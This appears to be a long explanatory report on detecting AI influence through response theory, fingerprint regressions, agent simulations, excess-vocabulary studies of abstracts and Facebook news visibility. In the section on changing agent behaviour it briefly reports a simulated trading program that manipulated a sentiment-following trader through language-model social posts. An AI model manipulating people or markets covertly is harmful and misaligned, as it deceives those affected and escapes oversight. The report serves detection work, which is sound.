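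response at time t = sum over causes of ε × ∫ G(t − s) g(s) ds,

where the integral covers all times s before t. Each term is one cause's fingerprint, so the result has the same form as the climate regression. It also implies that every scaling factor should equal 1 if the analyst's model is perfect.

G is a Green's function, which gives the effect a brief push still has after a certain time. Suppose one month of pressure leaves a rental index 0.5% higher in that month, 0.25% higher in the next and 0.125% higher in the one after. If the pressure continues, the effects add up, and the index is 0.5%, then 0.75%, then 0.875% higher. An analyst who saw only these totals could recover the original three numbers from the monthly increases. Lucarini and Chekroun obtained their Green's functions in this way, by switching on one cause at full strength, averaging many simulations and measuring how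 fast the average changed.

*A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science* (2026) explains that a Green's function depends on the type of pressure but not on how that pressure changes over time. If the pressure on the index is 1 unit in the first month, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, its effect in the third month is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 1, or about 2.1%. So one well-documented case could in principle supply the fingerprint for a later case with the same type of pressure but different timing.

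Lucarini and Chekroun tested the theory on two climate models. The first is an energy balance model that tracks temperature at 37 latitudes. They ran it 100 times, with carbon dioxide rising for a century and a burst of aerosols peaking after 50 years over part of the Northern Hemisphere. The scaling factors stayed close to 1 throughout. Between years 30 and 50 they could attribute the change to both causes, but natural variability hid the aerosols' effect as the burst faded. The second model, PLASIM, simulates the atmosphere and ocean on a grid of 2,048 points. In 40 runs with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year until it doubled, attribution was secure after the second decade.

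In both tests the same model produced the fingerprints and the "observations", so the tests support the mathematics but can't show what happens when the model is wrong. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental verification of the optimal fingerprint method in a Spin Resonance System*, used a physical system instead. They applied known magnetic fields and artificial noise to a vapor of rubidium atoms, and the measured response matched the theory. But they controlled the magnetic fields and knew the atoms' equation of motion, and a market analyst usually has neither advantage.

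Market prices also jump, while the original derivation assumes smooth random noise. *Kolmogorov Modes and Linear Response of Jump-Diffusion Models* (Chekroun, Zagli and Lucarini, 2024) extends the theory to systems with sudden jumps. It too mentions finance, but applies the theory only to two climate models.

### Where markets and media break the assumptions

The derivation holds only if the push is weak, the reference state is stable, the time profile of each cause is known, no major cause is left out, and the system is not close to a tipping point. A market or news feed can violate all five conditions, partly because the people in it may react to being measured.

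Pricing agents at a few rental firms might have a weak effect on the market, but agents at several hundred firms may replace much of its pricing. At that scale, doubling the number of agents need not double the effect. Lucarini and Chekroun handle moderate departures from proportionality by adding fingerprints for pairs of causes, but three causes can then require up to nine extra fingerprints.

The PLASIM runs started from points in a 4,000-year control run, which provided a stable reference state. The rental analyst has only twenty years of data, and the market changed in that time as firms merged and customers began to book online. Measurement can also disturb the reference state. If the statistics office announces that it will examine daily rates for signs of AI, firms may move their price increases into insurance and cleaning fees.

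A covert agent's time profile is, almost by definition, not on record. If an analyst infers it from movements in the index and then uses it to explain those movements, the argument is circular. The list of other possible causes is also open-ended. Climate studies usually need no more than about ten fingerprints, but rental prices respond to fuel, taxes, interest rates, tourism, mergers and new factors that can't be listed in advance.

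Near a tipping point, disturbances fade slowly and a small push can have a very large effect. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) illustrates how this could happen in a market, using a simulation with a simple artificial trader fitted to the decisions of language models. When trades had a moderate effect on prices, returns were close to a normal distribution. When trades moved prices more strongly, the same trader produced frequent extreme returns, with an excess kurtosis above 7 (a normal distribution has 0). The trader's fingerprint therefore depends on how strongly trades move prices as well as on its behavior.

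These conditions hold best for a small, documented rollout in a calm market, which is nearly the opposite of covert pressure. An analyst would have to learn the fingerprint from such a rollout and hope that it carries over to covert cases.

### Trading agents as measuring devices

One possible source of fingerprints is simulation with artificial agents. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik et al., 2026) describes trading agents trained with different goals and proposes using them as "measurement devices" for public data. Each agent decides every hour whether to sell, hold or buy a cryptocurrency, and learns by trial and reward. The "rational arbitrageur" is rewarded for returns relative to risk and penalized for volatility and frequent trading. The "manipulator" gets a bonus for frequent trading and prioritizes short-term rewards. The "herd-follower" gets a bonus for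 holding more after prices have risen. An analyst would feed real market conditions to the trained agents and record how intensely each type would trade.

In a pilot with three cryptocurrencies and about 1,750 hours of prices for each, the types of trader left different traces. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy losses, and manipulators had the fewest but longest. These findings come from single training runs and charts inspected by eye, although the paper's methods section describes averages over five runs. On two of the three currencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned never to invest.

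A bigger limitation is that the agents trade at historical prices, which they can't move. The pilot's losses are those of the trading strategies, so they show what happens to each type of trader. A fingerprint has to show how a trader affects the market, and no agent in this simulation can affect it, including the manipulator.

The proposed measure also gives a reading whether or not such a trader is present. The herd-follower relies mostly on recent price momentum, so its "intensity" would be high after any rally. Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge that intensity may be a proxy for known signals such as momentum, and point to controls and placebo tests as a partial remedy.

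*Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (Wilinski, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated exchange where trades move prices, with 1,590 traders of 15 known types. A classifier trained on labeled examples, using nine standard measures of each trader's orders, identified 85% of traders correctly. But two-thirds of the traders belonged to a single type that traded at random and was easy to recognize. Among the other 14 types, the classifier identified about 59% of traders, calculated from the published figures. Adding nine measures designed with some knowledge of the strategies raised this to 97%. Traders who acted on outside information about an asset's value were the hardest to identify, and one of the two classifiers tested recognized none of them from the standard measures.

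Real markets come without labels. When Wilinski and colleagues grouped the traders without using labels, accuracy was 94% with nine groups but 75% with fifteen, the true number. The analyst in their study also had every order from every trader, which is far more data than a price index contains.

### How well simulated people match real ones

A simulation of the rental market would need to include customers and human-run rivals as well as pricing agents to produce a usable fingerprint. The agents may be easier to simulate, since an analyst can sometimes run the same model that a vendor uses. Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate the people, with mixed results.

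The most encouraging evidence comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, which covers 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The effects in GPT-4's simulated answers correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large. That error may be tolerable in a fingerprint, because if every simulated effect is 1.5 times too large, the scaling factor is 0.67 and detection is unaffected. But the simulated respondents answered separately, whereas people in markets and on social media react to one another.

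Interaction makes the task much harder. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models act out 30 classic social experiments. It scored each model by the share of runs with an effect in the same direction as the human study, minus the share with the opposite effect. The best model scored 0.847 when it predicted the direction, but 0.453 when its agents acted out the experiment. Averaged over all eight models, the simulations scored 0.533 for markets, reputation and labor, though this category had only three experiments. For networks and communication they scored 0.011, so they were wrong about as often as right. The best model's overall score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on how a general instruction was worded.

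Zheng and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen even when individual behavior looks right. Two individuals each choose 0 or 1 at random, then one sees the other's choice and may switch. If people copy the choice they see, the pair always matches, whereas if simulated agents do the opposite, the pair never matches. In both cases each individual still chooses 1 half the time, so comparing individual choices would reveal no difference. A fingerprint based on this simulation would have the wrong sign, with the two choices negatively correlated instead of positively.

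Simulations can also match human behaviour at first and then diverge from it. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had language models play a game in which four players pay into a common pot. Eight of eleven models matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the tenth. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, while seven of the models contributed more. In another game, swapping the order of two options cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better.

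The control runs would also be unreliable. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 papers, 14 of which compared their simulations with real data. Most of those that checked variability found less of it than among humans. Control runs with too little variability would lead to false detections, as they do in climate studies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) recommends testing simulated societies against records such as social media logs, which would at least expose this problem.

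However, the differences between AI and human traders could serve as a fingerprint. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated a 1962 market experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, in which theory predicts a price of $2.00. By the fifth round, human prices were typically within 3.5% of that price. The corresponding deviation was 11.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

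But the models also differed from one another. In the last round, the average price was $1.82 with GPT-5.4, below the predicted price, and $2.24 with Gemini, above it. Behavior also depends on the prompt. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that changing the prompts could enlarge or shrink price bubbles among AI traders. An analyst might therefore need a separate fingerprint for each combination of model and prompt.

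Studies also disagree on how AI traders differ from people. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which AI traders' markets looked "too rational", which is hard to reconcile with the poor convergence that Struski and colleagues found. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI agents took part more often than people had in the same experiment, but concentrated their trade on far fewer sellers. Some other simulations have produced more herding, and some less. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found that no study it reviewed had applied market-wide measures of herding to live agent trading, so nobody knows which result holds there.

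### Sampled output and dated deployments

An analyst with access to a model can also sample its output directly, for example by asking it thousands of times what price it would charge, and compare the answers with human ones. This is most useful when the output is what is being studied, as with written text. In a market, sampling shows how the model would push prices but not how customers and rivals would respond, so it can't supply the Green's function. The answers may also depend on a prompt that only the vendor knows, which is a serious problem if the order of two options can matter as much as Bin Tareaf found.

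Data from past deployments with known dates include the response. When a platform turns on an AI feature for everyone on one day, it does roughly what Lucarini and Chekroun did in their simulations, but with real people. *Interpretable and Equation-Free Response Theory for Complex Systems* (2025) describes how to analyze such data without knowing the system's equations, by fitting the Green's function as a sum of decaying exponentials.

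Each deployment happens only once, so its effect is mixed with the effects of whatever else happened that month. If 25 cities adopt a system at different times and their fluctuations are independent, averaging across them reduces the noise to a fifth. A nationwide fuel shock would break that independence. The result may also be out of date by the time anyone needs it, because next year's model may push differently. Firms that announce their software may also use it more cautiously than firms that hide it. Even so, deployments with known dates seem the most trustworthy of these sources, because they don't require simulating people.

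### If the agent keeps changing what it does

An AI system may not have the stable fingerprint that all of this assumes, because an optimizer does whatever works. A car rental company's pricing agent might raise daily rates in one city, add fees in another and hold back cars in a third. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated trading program that also controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate a trader that followed public sentiment, which raised the program's own profit by about 50%. An analyst who examined only its trades would have missed the posts.

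Even a system that optimizes nothing can have varying effects. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions in which AI-generated participants could consult an AI adviser. An adviser that agreed or disagreed with the user had more influence when it knew the user's profile. A neutral adviser had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider offer these results as hypotheses because the participants were language models too, but the results suggest that one system can have different fingerprints in different groups.

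Response theory provides a partial answer. In Lucarini and Chekroun's equations, a push may depend on the current state of the system. An agent with a fixed rule therefore counts as one type of push, even if its actions vary with circumstances. The agent's Green's function changes when its rule changes, for example when the vendor retrains it.

A more practical fingerprint is the pattern of changes in outcomes, regardless of which actions caused them. Suppose rental staff in three cities have always set prices 25% above cost, and a 1% price increase loses about 3% of bookings in the first city, 5% in the second and 9% in the third. If a 1% increase loses e% of bookings, the most profitable price is e/(e − 1) times cost, which is 50%, 25% and 12.5% above cost in the three cities. Agents that learn to maximize profit will therefore change prices by +20%, 0% and −10%, whether through rates,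 fees or discounts.

A rise in vehicle costs, by contrast, would raise all three prices by the same percentage. The two patterns have a correlation of only 0.26, so a regression can easily separate them. A national index would hide the difference, because the average price in the three cities rises by just 3%.

### Similar goals are hard to separate

This approach requires the analyst to guess the right goal, and it can't show who is pursuing that goal. Suppose some firms keep their human staff but send them on a course in revenue management. The staff learn the same lesson less thoroughly and change prices by +14%, +4% and −4%. These changes have a correlation of 0.95 with the agents' changes.

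Adding a second fingerprint to the regression multiplies the variance of the first one's scaling factor by

1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the two after weighting for noise. At r = 0.5 the variance rises by a third. At 0.95 it rises about tenfold, and at 0.99 about fiftyfold. In the earlier three-region climate example, a correlation of 0.77 was enough to make the interval nearly 60% wider.

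Suppose the agents' scaling factor is 1 with a standard error of 0.3 when theirs is the only fingerprint in the regression. The 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 1.59, which excludes zero, so the analyst detects the agents. Adding the trained staff's fingerprint, which has a correlation of 0.95 with the agents', raises the standard error to 0.96. If the estimate is still 1, the interval now runs from −0.88 to 2.88, which includes zero, so the analyst can no longer detect the agents. To get the old precision back, the analyst would need about ten times as much independent data.

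But the sum of the two scaling factors still has a standard error of about 0.3 if the two fingerprints have the same overall strength. The analyst could then say with some confidence that either the software or the staff had begun to price for profit, but not which. Lucarini and Chekroun could separate carbon dioxide from aerosols, whose effects on global temperature partly cancel, because the two act most strongly in different places. The rental analyst needs a similar contrast, such as an outage at the software vendor that stops the agents while the staff keep working.

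## Estimating what would have happened without AI: the case of written text

Most analysts have no software outage during which to observe what happens without AI, so they have to estimate the counterfactual baseline from data that AI did not affect, taken from earlier years, other places or both. This approach is most developed for written text, because millions of dated documents exist from before and after the release of ChatGPT.

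### Four ways to build a baseline

In an invented city, rental firms charged an average of €50 a day in 2022, €52 in 2023 and €54 in 2024. At the start of 2025 they all switched to pricing agents, and the average for that year was €59.

The simplest baseline extrapolates the earlier trend. Prices had been rising by €2 a year, so the analyst expects €56 and puts the agents' effect at €3. This estimate is right only if prices would have kept rising at the same pace without the agents. If vehicles also became more expensive in 2025, the analyst will count that as an effect of AI.

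An interrupted time series also uses the data from after the switch. The analyst fits

price in month t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T + noise,

where I is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, and T counts the months since the switch. β₁ is the old monthly rise, β₂ is a sudden jump and β₃ is a change in slope. With a jump of €1 and an extra rise of €0.15 a month, the effect after a year is 1 + 12 × 0.15 = €2.80. This separates a sudden change from a gradual one, but it still assumes that the old line would have continued and that nothing else happened around the same time. The analyst also has to know the date in advance. Anyone who searches for the month where the line bends most will find one, with or without agents.

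Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. In a nearby city without agents, prices had also been rising by €2 a year, but they rose by €3 in 2025. The first city's prices rose by €5, so the estimated effect is 5 − 3 = €2. The estimate from extrapolation was €1 too high because something other than the agents raised prices in both cities. This method assumes that prices would have risen equally in the two cities without the agents, and that the agents in one city did not affect prices in the other.

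Sometimes no single city is a good match. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several cities, with the weights chosen to reproduce the first city's past. Suppose prices went from €40 to €41 to €42 in one comparison city and from €60 to €63 to €66 in another. Their average is €50, €52 and €54, which matches the first city's prices exactly. If the two comparison cities reach €43.50 and €70.50 in 2025, their average is €57 and the estimated effect is again €2. Using either city alone would have given a poor estimate (€3.50 or €0.50). The method assumes that weights that worked in the past still work, and three years of data is far too little to be confident of that. It also requires every city in the average to be free of the agents' influence.

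Nobody can check these assumptions directly, but placebo tests show how far a method misses when there is no AI effect to find.

### Excess vocabulary

The best-known baseline for text is a trend extrapolation. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. They then compared each word's share in 2024 with a projection from its 2021 and 2022 shares, leaving out 2023 because language models might already have affected it.

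An earlier version of the paper, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, gives the formula for the projection:

q = p(−2) + 2 × max(p(−2) − p(−3), 0),

where p(−2) is the word's share two years before the target year and p(−3) its share three years before. If a word was in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 10.4% in 2022, the projection for 2024 is 10.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 11.2%. If the word had been getting rarer, the formula would hold it at its 2022 level. This makes the estimated excess smaller than it would be if the decline continued.

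The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher in 2024 than projected. Kobak and colleagues conclude that a language model processed at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts. They reason that processed abstracts must account for the surplus, which counts each abstract once however often it repeats the word. The true share could be much higher, since a model can write an abstract without using "potential".

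Combining words raises the lower bound. A set of 291 rarer words, selected automatically, gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points. Ten common words picked by hand, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4 points. The researchers use the average, 13.5%, as their lower bound for 2024.

The formula alone cannot distinguish AI from other causes. During the pandemic, words such as "coronavirus" had excesses of up to 6 points, more than "potential" had in 2024. The kinds of words in excess in 2024 point to language models. Kobak and colleagues labelled 900 excess words by hand and found that those from the pandemic years were almost all about subject matter, while those from 2024 were almost all matters of style. Before the pandemic, from 2013 to 2019, no word had an excess above 1 point.

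The 13.5% figure is now out of date. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) cites later work by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, who estimated the share at 53% of biomedical abstracts in 2025 and 89% of full papers in December of that year. It also cites a study of 7.3 million articles from four publishers, in which the share with signs of AI language rose from 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. These later figures are estimates, while the 13.5% is a lower bound, so actual use probably grew less steeply than the figures suggest.

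### A false 30-fold excess

Lee's own study is the most thorough test of the method so far. It covers 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2,282 journals, published between 2018 and August 2026. Korean verbs take many endings, so Lee counted dictionary forms instead of the words as printed. The baseline for each form was a straight line fitted to its share from 2018 to 2022. An AI agent wrote all the study's code and English text under Lee's direction, and Lee has released the code and word counts.

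Lee first ran the method on a year before ChatGPT, when it should have found nothing. But some phrases, such as "conclusion and suggestions", appeared about 30 times as often as expected, because some journals had begun to divide their abstracts into labelled parts and the program counted the labels. The set of journals in the database had also changed from year to year. Lee removed the labels and kept only journals with at least five abstracts in both the earlier and the later period.

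The 30-fold rise came before any chatbot was available to cause it. If Lee had looked only at the years after ChatGPT, the rise might have seemed like a large AI effect. An analyst of rental prices could make the same mistake if, for example, a booking website began including insurance in its listed rates.

### Placebo years

After these repairs, Lee ran placebo tests by repeating the method on 2020, 2021 and 2022, with many combinations of earlier years as the baseline. A small error in slope grows with every year of projection, so a line that is too flat by half a point a year is 2 points too low after four years. Lee therefore compared each real result with placebo results projected over the same number of years.

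The single-word figures cover only words that were at least 1.5 times as common as expected. Without this rule, very common words dominate, because a word in half of all abstracts produces a 2-point excess if it drifts by only 4% of its own frequency. The largest placebo result without the rule was 6.3 points. With the rule, the largest placebo results at each distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 points, and the smallest result in any single run was 0.1.

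| Target year | Years projected | Single word: largest placebo excess | Single word: measured excess | Word set: placebo range | Word set: measured excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | no words qualified | no words qualified |
| 2024 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 0.6 to 2.2 | 20.6 |
| 2026 (to August) | 4 | 2.2 | 16.1 | 2.1 to 2.9 | 33.0 |

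All figures are in percentage points. The 16.1 comes from *sisahada* ("to suggest"), which appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026 against an expected 5.3%. The 33.0 comes from a set of 47 style words. The share of abstracts containing at least one of them was 25.7% in 2018, 26.5% in 2022 and 26.6% in 2023, then rose to 30.0% in 2024, 42.4% in 2025 and 60.1% in 2026.

Lee chose the 47 words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half. This prevents the common error of picking the words that happened to rise most and then reporting their rise in the same data. The 95% interval for the set is 30.8 to 35.4 points. Lee calculated it by resampling whole journals, since abstracts in the same journal tend to resemble each other. For the single-word bounds, treating every abstract as independent would have made the intervals about 19% narrower.

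The gap between 33.0 and 2.9 is too wide for chance drift to plausibly explain. But the 19 placebo runs share only three target years, and only one of them projects four years ahead, using a line through 2017 and 2018 to predict 2022. No placebo run matches the setup behind the 2026 result, which has five baseline years and a four-year projection, because that would require data from 2014. The tests are good evidence that the Korean excess is real, but they would be a poor basis for judging an excess of 3 or 4 points.

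### Other explanations for the Korean shift

Even a real excess may have causes other than AI. For example, the 2026 abstracts contained about a tenth more distinct words than the 2022 abstracts, which makes any given word more likely to appear. Correcting for this lowers the single-word bound from 16.1 to 13.8 points. But AI may have caused the increase in distinct words, so the correction probably removes too much.

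Researchers may also have changed topics. Lee had three language models sort the words into style and topic, and the models often disagreed. When Lee kept only the 12 words that all three classed as style, the excess fell from 33.0 to 14.7 points, partly because a shorter list catches fewer abstracts. Lee also matched each 2026 abstract with the earlier abstract from the same journal that had the most similar title. The difference in marker words was 34.1 points, almost the same as without matching. The matching test is weak evidence because most of the matched titles were not very similar, but both tests suggest that topics explain only part of the change.

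AI may instead have changed the English abstracts, which most of these articles also have, and authors may have carried the style over into Korean. The English abstracts did change first, in 2023, while the Korean ones began to change in late 2024. Among 2026 articles with no marker words in English, 47% still had one in Korean, compared with about 25% before ChatGPT. Lee takes this as a sign that the Korean shift does not depend on the English one. However, a model can write an English abstract without marker words, and Lee's correction for this lowers the 47% to between 21% and 45%. The low end of that range is below the pre-ChatGPT level, so the Korean shift may be confined to articles with AI-written English.

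### What the models write

To test whether language models favour the rising words, Lee had five models produce 1,437 Korean abstracts under sixteen conditions. In some conditions the models drafted an abstract from a title alone, and in others they polished, rewrote or translated an existing one. All the source material was from 2019, so its subjects could not reflect later events. The study can therefore identify the words models favour without relying on the trend in published abstracts.

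For most words, the models' usage matched the changes in real abstracts well. When drafting abstracts of realistic length, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna used "suggest" in 27% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 41%. The share of real abstracts using the word had risen from 5% in 2019 to 22% in 2026. Neither model used "look into", a plain verb that had fallen from 7% of real abstracts to 1%.

Word choice also varied with the age of the model. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, used "contribute" in 77% of its drafts, and EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from the same year, used it in 72%. Newer models used it in 5–20%. The share of published abstracts containing the word peaked at 11.9% in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026, as would be expected if writers had moved to newer models. Publicity about a marker word can also reduce its use, but that would not explain the differences between models. An analyst still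 using a word list from 2024 would have missed much of the AI writing of 2026.

The word "structural" was an exception. It rose from 2.4% of abstracts in 2022 to 15.1% in 2026, the third-largest increase of any style word, but no model used it in more than 6% of its texts under any condition. Lee suggests that the increase came either from tools outside the test or from a change in how people write. The word is not in the set used to calculate the 33.0-point bound, but if people made this change without AI, they may have made some of the others too.

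### From a floor to a share

Readers naturally want to know what share of abstracts a language model processed. Call this share π, and let s be the chance that a processed abstract contains a marker word. If P is the observed share with a marker and Q the share expected without AI, then

P = πs + (1 − π)Q, so π = (P − Q) / (s − Q).

Since s − Q can't exceed 1, π is at least as large as the excess, P − Q. A more precise estimate requires a value for s, which depends on what authors ask the models to do.

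When GPT-5.6-luna drafted abstracts from titles, 68% of them contained at least one of the 47 words. If authors used AI in that way, π is 33.0 / (68 − 27), or about 81%. Across the three models that drafted at realistic length, estimates of π ranged from 77% to 97%. When models rewrote an existing draft, only 40–48% of the results contained any of the words, which puts π above 100%, an impossible value. Polishing changed the frequency of the words even less. So either authors rely on AI more heavily than in these rewriting and polishing tests, or their models use these words more often.

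Holzwarth and colleagues avoid choosing a value for s by setting it to 1, as if every processed text contained a marker. For the same 47 words, this gives 45%. Lee also tried their full method, which searches for the set of words that gives the highest estimate. When Lee chose the words using one half of the journals and measured the share in the other half, the result for 2026 was 72.1%. When Lee searched and measured in the same half, it was 81.1%. Some of that 9-point difference is probably an artifact of using the same data for both steps.

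The same abstracts therefore yield estimates from 33% to 97%, depending on the assumptions. Topaz and Bahl, in a critique that Lee discusses, object that a shift in words is not a calibrated measure of how many people use AI, and that researchers should not use it to explain who does. Lee accepts the first point and reports the lower bound as the main result. The second is a problem for comparisons between groups. Kobak and colleagues found bounds of about 5% for the United Kingdom and about 20% for China and South Korea, but they acknowledge that native English speakers may use AI just as often and be better at deleting the words it overuses.

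The objection does much less damage to the finding that the language changed, because that finding depends on P and Q and doesn't require a value for s.

### A known date and four kinds of preprint

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, applied an interrupted time series analysis to 638,937 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), with November 2022 as the break. They examined artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine separately, tracking 76 features of the abstracts month by month, including particular words, punctuation, word length and sentence structure.

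The trends of many features changed in all four groups. Use of "across" accelerated, words grew longer and the grammatical structure of sentences became shallower. But a model with a single change of slope handles temporary changes badly. For example, "delve" rose steeply and then fell, and its estimated slope change was negative and not statistically significant. Hubarava and Ineichen therefore also extrapolated earlier trends to 2023 and 2024, and found that 174 of the 304 feature-group combinations departed significantly from them.

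Their placebo tests make this evidence of a break less overwhelming than it looks. They moved the break to January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 and fitted the time-series model again. For "across" in AI abstracts, the slope change at the true date was 6.10 standard deviations a year. At the false dates it was 2.98, 3.65, 4.19 and 4.80, so the same method shows a large effect in January 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

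Part of this may be unavoidable, because a false break in 2021 picks up some of a real change in 2022 if the later months stay in the data. Hubarava and Ineichen attribute the placebo results to drift already under way, and note that the true date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, which supports a faster change after late 2022. The placebo results also show that the size of an estimate, or its statistical significance, is a bad guide when the earlier trend was not a straight line. The 174 significant results have the same weakness, because they too depend on extending a straight line.

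Hubarava and Ineichen do not claim that language models caused the changes. Machine translation, new editorial practices and fashion are other possible causes, and the study has no comparison group that could rule them out.

### When people pick up the vocabulary

A comparison group would need writers whom AI has not influenced, and they are becoming hard to find. Lee cites a study by Yakura and colleagues, who applied a synthetic control to hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks. After ChatGPT's release, words that it favours, such as "delve", abruptly became more frequent in spontaneous speech. People in unscripted conversation are not reading out a chatbot's answer, so they must have begun to use the words themselves.

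A difference-in-differences study underestimates AI's effect on writing if authors who don't use AI pick up the style of those who do. Suppose the share of abstracts containing marker words rises from 20% to 50% among authors who use AI, entirely because of AI. Authors who don't use it read those abstracts and start to copy the style, so their share rises from 20% to 30%. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an effect of 20 points, but the effect on AI users was 30. A synthetic control built from the second group has the same problem. In a rental market, firms without AI agents could cause a similar error by following the prices of firms that have them.

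Trend extrapolation needs no comparison group, but it errs in the other direction because it counts the imitators' extra words as if a model had processed their abstracts. Kobak and colleagues expected imitation to be much smaller and slower than direct use. Lee treats the absence of imitation as an assumption, and the 33.0 points can be read as AI use only if it holds.

Lee did find one pattern that seems hard to explain by words spreading one at a time. In 2026, 7.3% of abstracts with at least one of five rising words also contained the old-fashioned "take a look at", compared with 12.7% of other abstracts. In 2019 the two figures were about equal. Whole abstracts seem to switch from one style to the other. A language model would produce this pattern, but so would an author who had fully adopted the new style.

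Text written before ChatGPT will always be free of its influence, but later studies have to project further ahead from it. Lee had to project four years ahead for 2026, and a similar study of 2030 would have to project eight. The placebo errors for single words were already 2.2 points for projections four years ahead, up from 0.5 points for one year ahead.

### Widespread use without a target

These methods can detect AI use in bulk, given a known release date, a long record from before it, and models that anyone can sample. They neither identify which abstracts a model wrote nor show optimization pressure. Juzek and Ward, whose work Lee cites, trace the overused words mainly to preference tuning, a stage of training that steers a model toward answers people rate highly. If they are right, the training selected for approval, and the vocabulary of science changed as a by-product. Their account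 does not imply that the models would use "delve" less if other writers stopped copying it.

A search for optimization pressure would have to start from an outcome somebody could want, such as abstracts that describe one company's drug favourably. The same baselines could show whether descriptions had become more favourable than expected. The analyst would then need to find out whether the models' wording changed when praise stopped helping the company, which cannot be determined only by counting words in published abstracts.

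## Information flows: tracing a change in attention to a ranking algorithm

Many people would like to control what gets attention, and on a social network the ranking algorithm largely determines this. In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would test ways of showing people less political content. In January 2025 its owner, Meta, announced that it would stop holding such content back. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, measured what happened to news between the two announcements. They could not inspect the algorithm, so they faced much the same problem as an analyst looking for covert pressure, except that Meta had published its policy.

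### Eleven changepoints in nine years

The study covers 5,243,302 Facebook posts that 40 American news organizations, including Fox News and Reuters, published between January 2016 and February 2025. Users gave these posts 7.9 billion reactions, such as likes. For comparison, the researchers collected 396,468 posts from 21 pages that do not publish news, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Basketball Association.

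The researchers used reactions to estimate visibility because they had view counts for only some posts. For those posts, the correlation between reactions and views was 0.79, which makes reactions a decent proxy. But a drop in reactions could mean either that fewer people saw the posts or that people became less inclined to click "like".

Talaga and colleagues first looked for changepoints, dates at which the level or trend of a series shifts. They estimated each outlet's expected reactions for each day, divided them by that outlet's average so that a small magazine counted as much as Fox News, and averaged the results by week. They also made a second series that tracks how much reactions vary. A program called BEAST fitted a chain of straight lines to each series and estimated the probability of a break in each week. Its results depend partly on random sampling, so the researchers ran it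 1,000 times and kept the dates where the average probability of a nearby break was at least one half. They found 11 changepoints, which divide the nine years into 12 periods.

Another model estimated the average reactions to a post in each period. The last column below shows the change for news divided by the change for other pages. In April 2022, for example, reactions to news fell to 0.66 times their previous level while reactions to other pages rose to 1.49 times theirs, so the ratio is 0.66 / 1.49 = 0.44.

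| Period begins | Reactions per news post | Reactions per non-news post | Change in news relative to non-news (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 1,995 | 4,366 | – |
| July 2016 | 3,376 | 5,157 | 1.43 (0.69–2.99) |
| March 2017 | 1,961 | 3,394 | 0.88 (0.42–1.84) |
| March 2018 | 1,550 | 3,713 | 0.72 (0.35–1.50) |
| April 2020 | 2,395 | 4,438 | 1.29 (0.63–2.67) |
| March 2021 | 1,966 | 3,949 | 0.92 (0.45–1.90) |
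| July 2021 | 1,783 | 4,272 | 0.84 (0.41–1.73) |
| April 2022 | 1,180 | 6,385 | 0.44 (0.22–0.90) |
| October 2022 | 835 | 5,477 | 0.82 (0.40–1.68) |
| July 2023 | 517 | 7,879 | 0.43 (0.21–0.88) |
| March 2024 | 649 | 7,691 | 1.29 (0.63–2.64) |
| December 2024 | 1,200 | 8,153 | 1.74 (0.83–3.66) |

Some dates in this comparison differ by up to three weeks from those in the news-only analysis.

Reactions to news fell by 78% between the period that began in April 2020 and the one that began in July 2023. The first period includes a presidential election and much of the pandemic, when people paid unusual attention to news, but the fall is still 76% when measured from the average for 2016 to early 2021. Reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78% between the same two periods.

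### Fewer posts, fewer users or less interest

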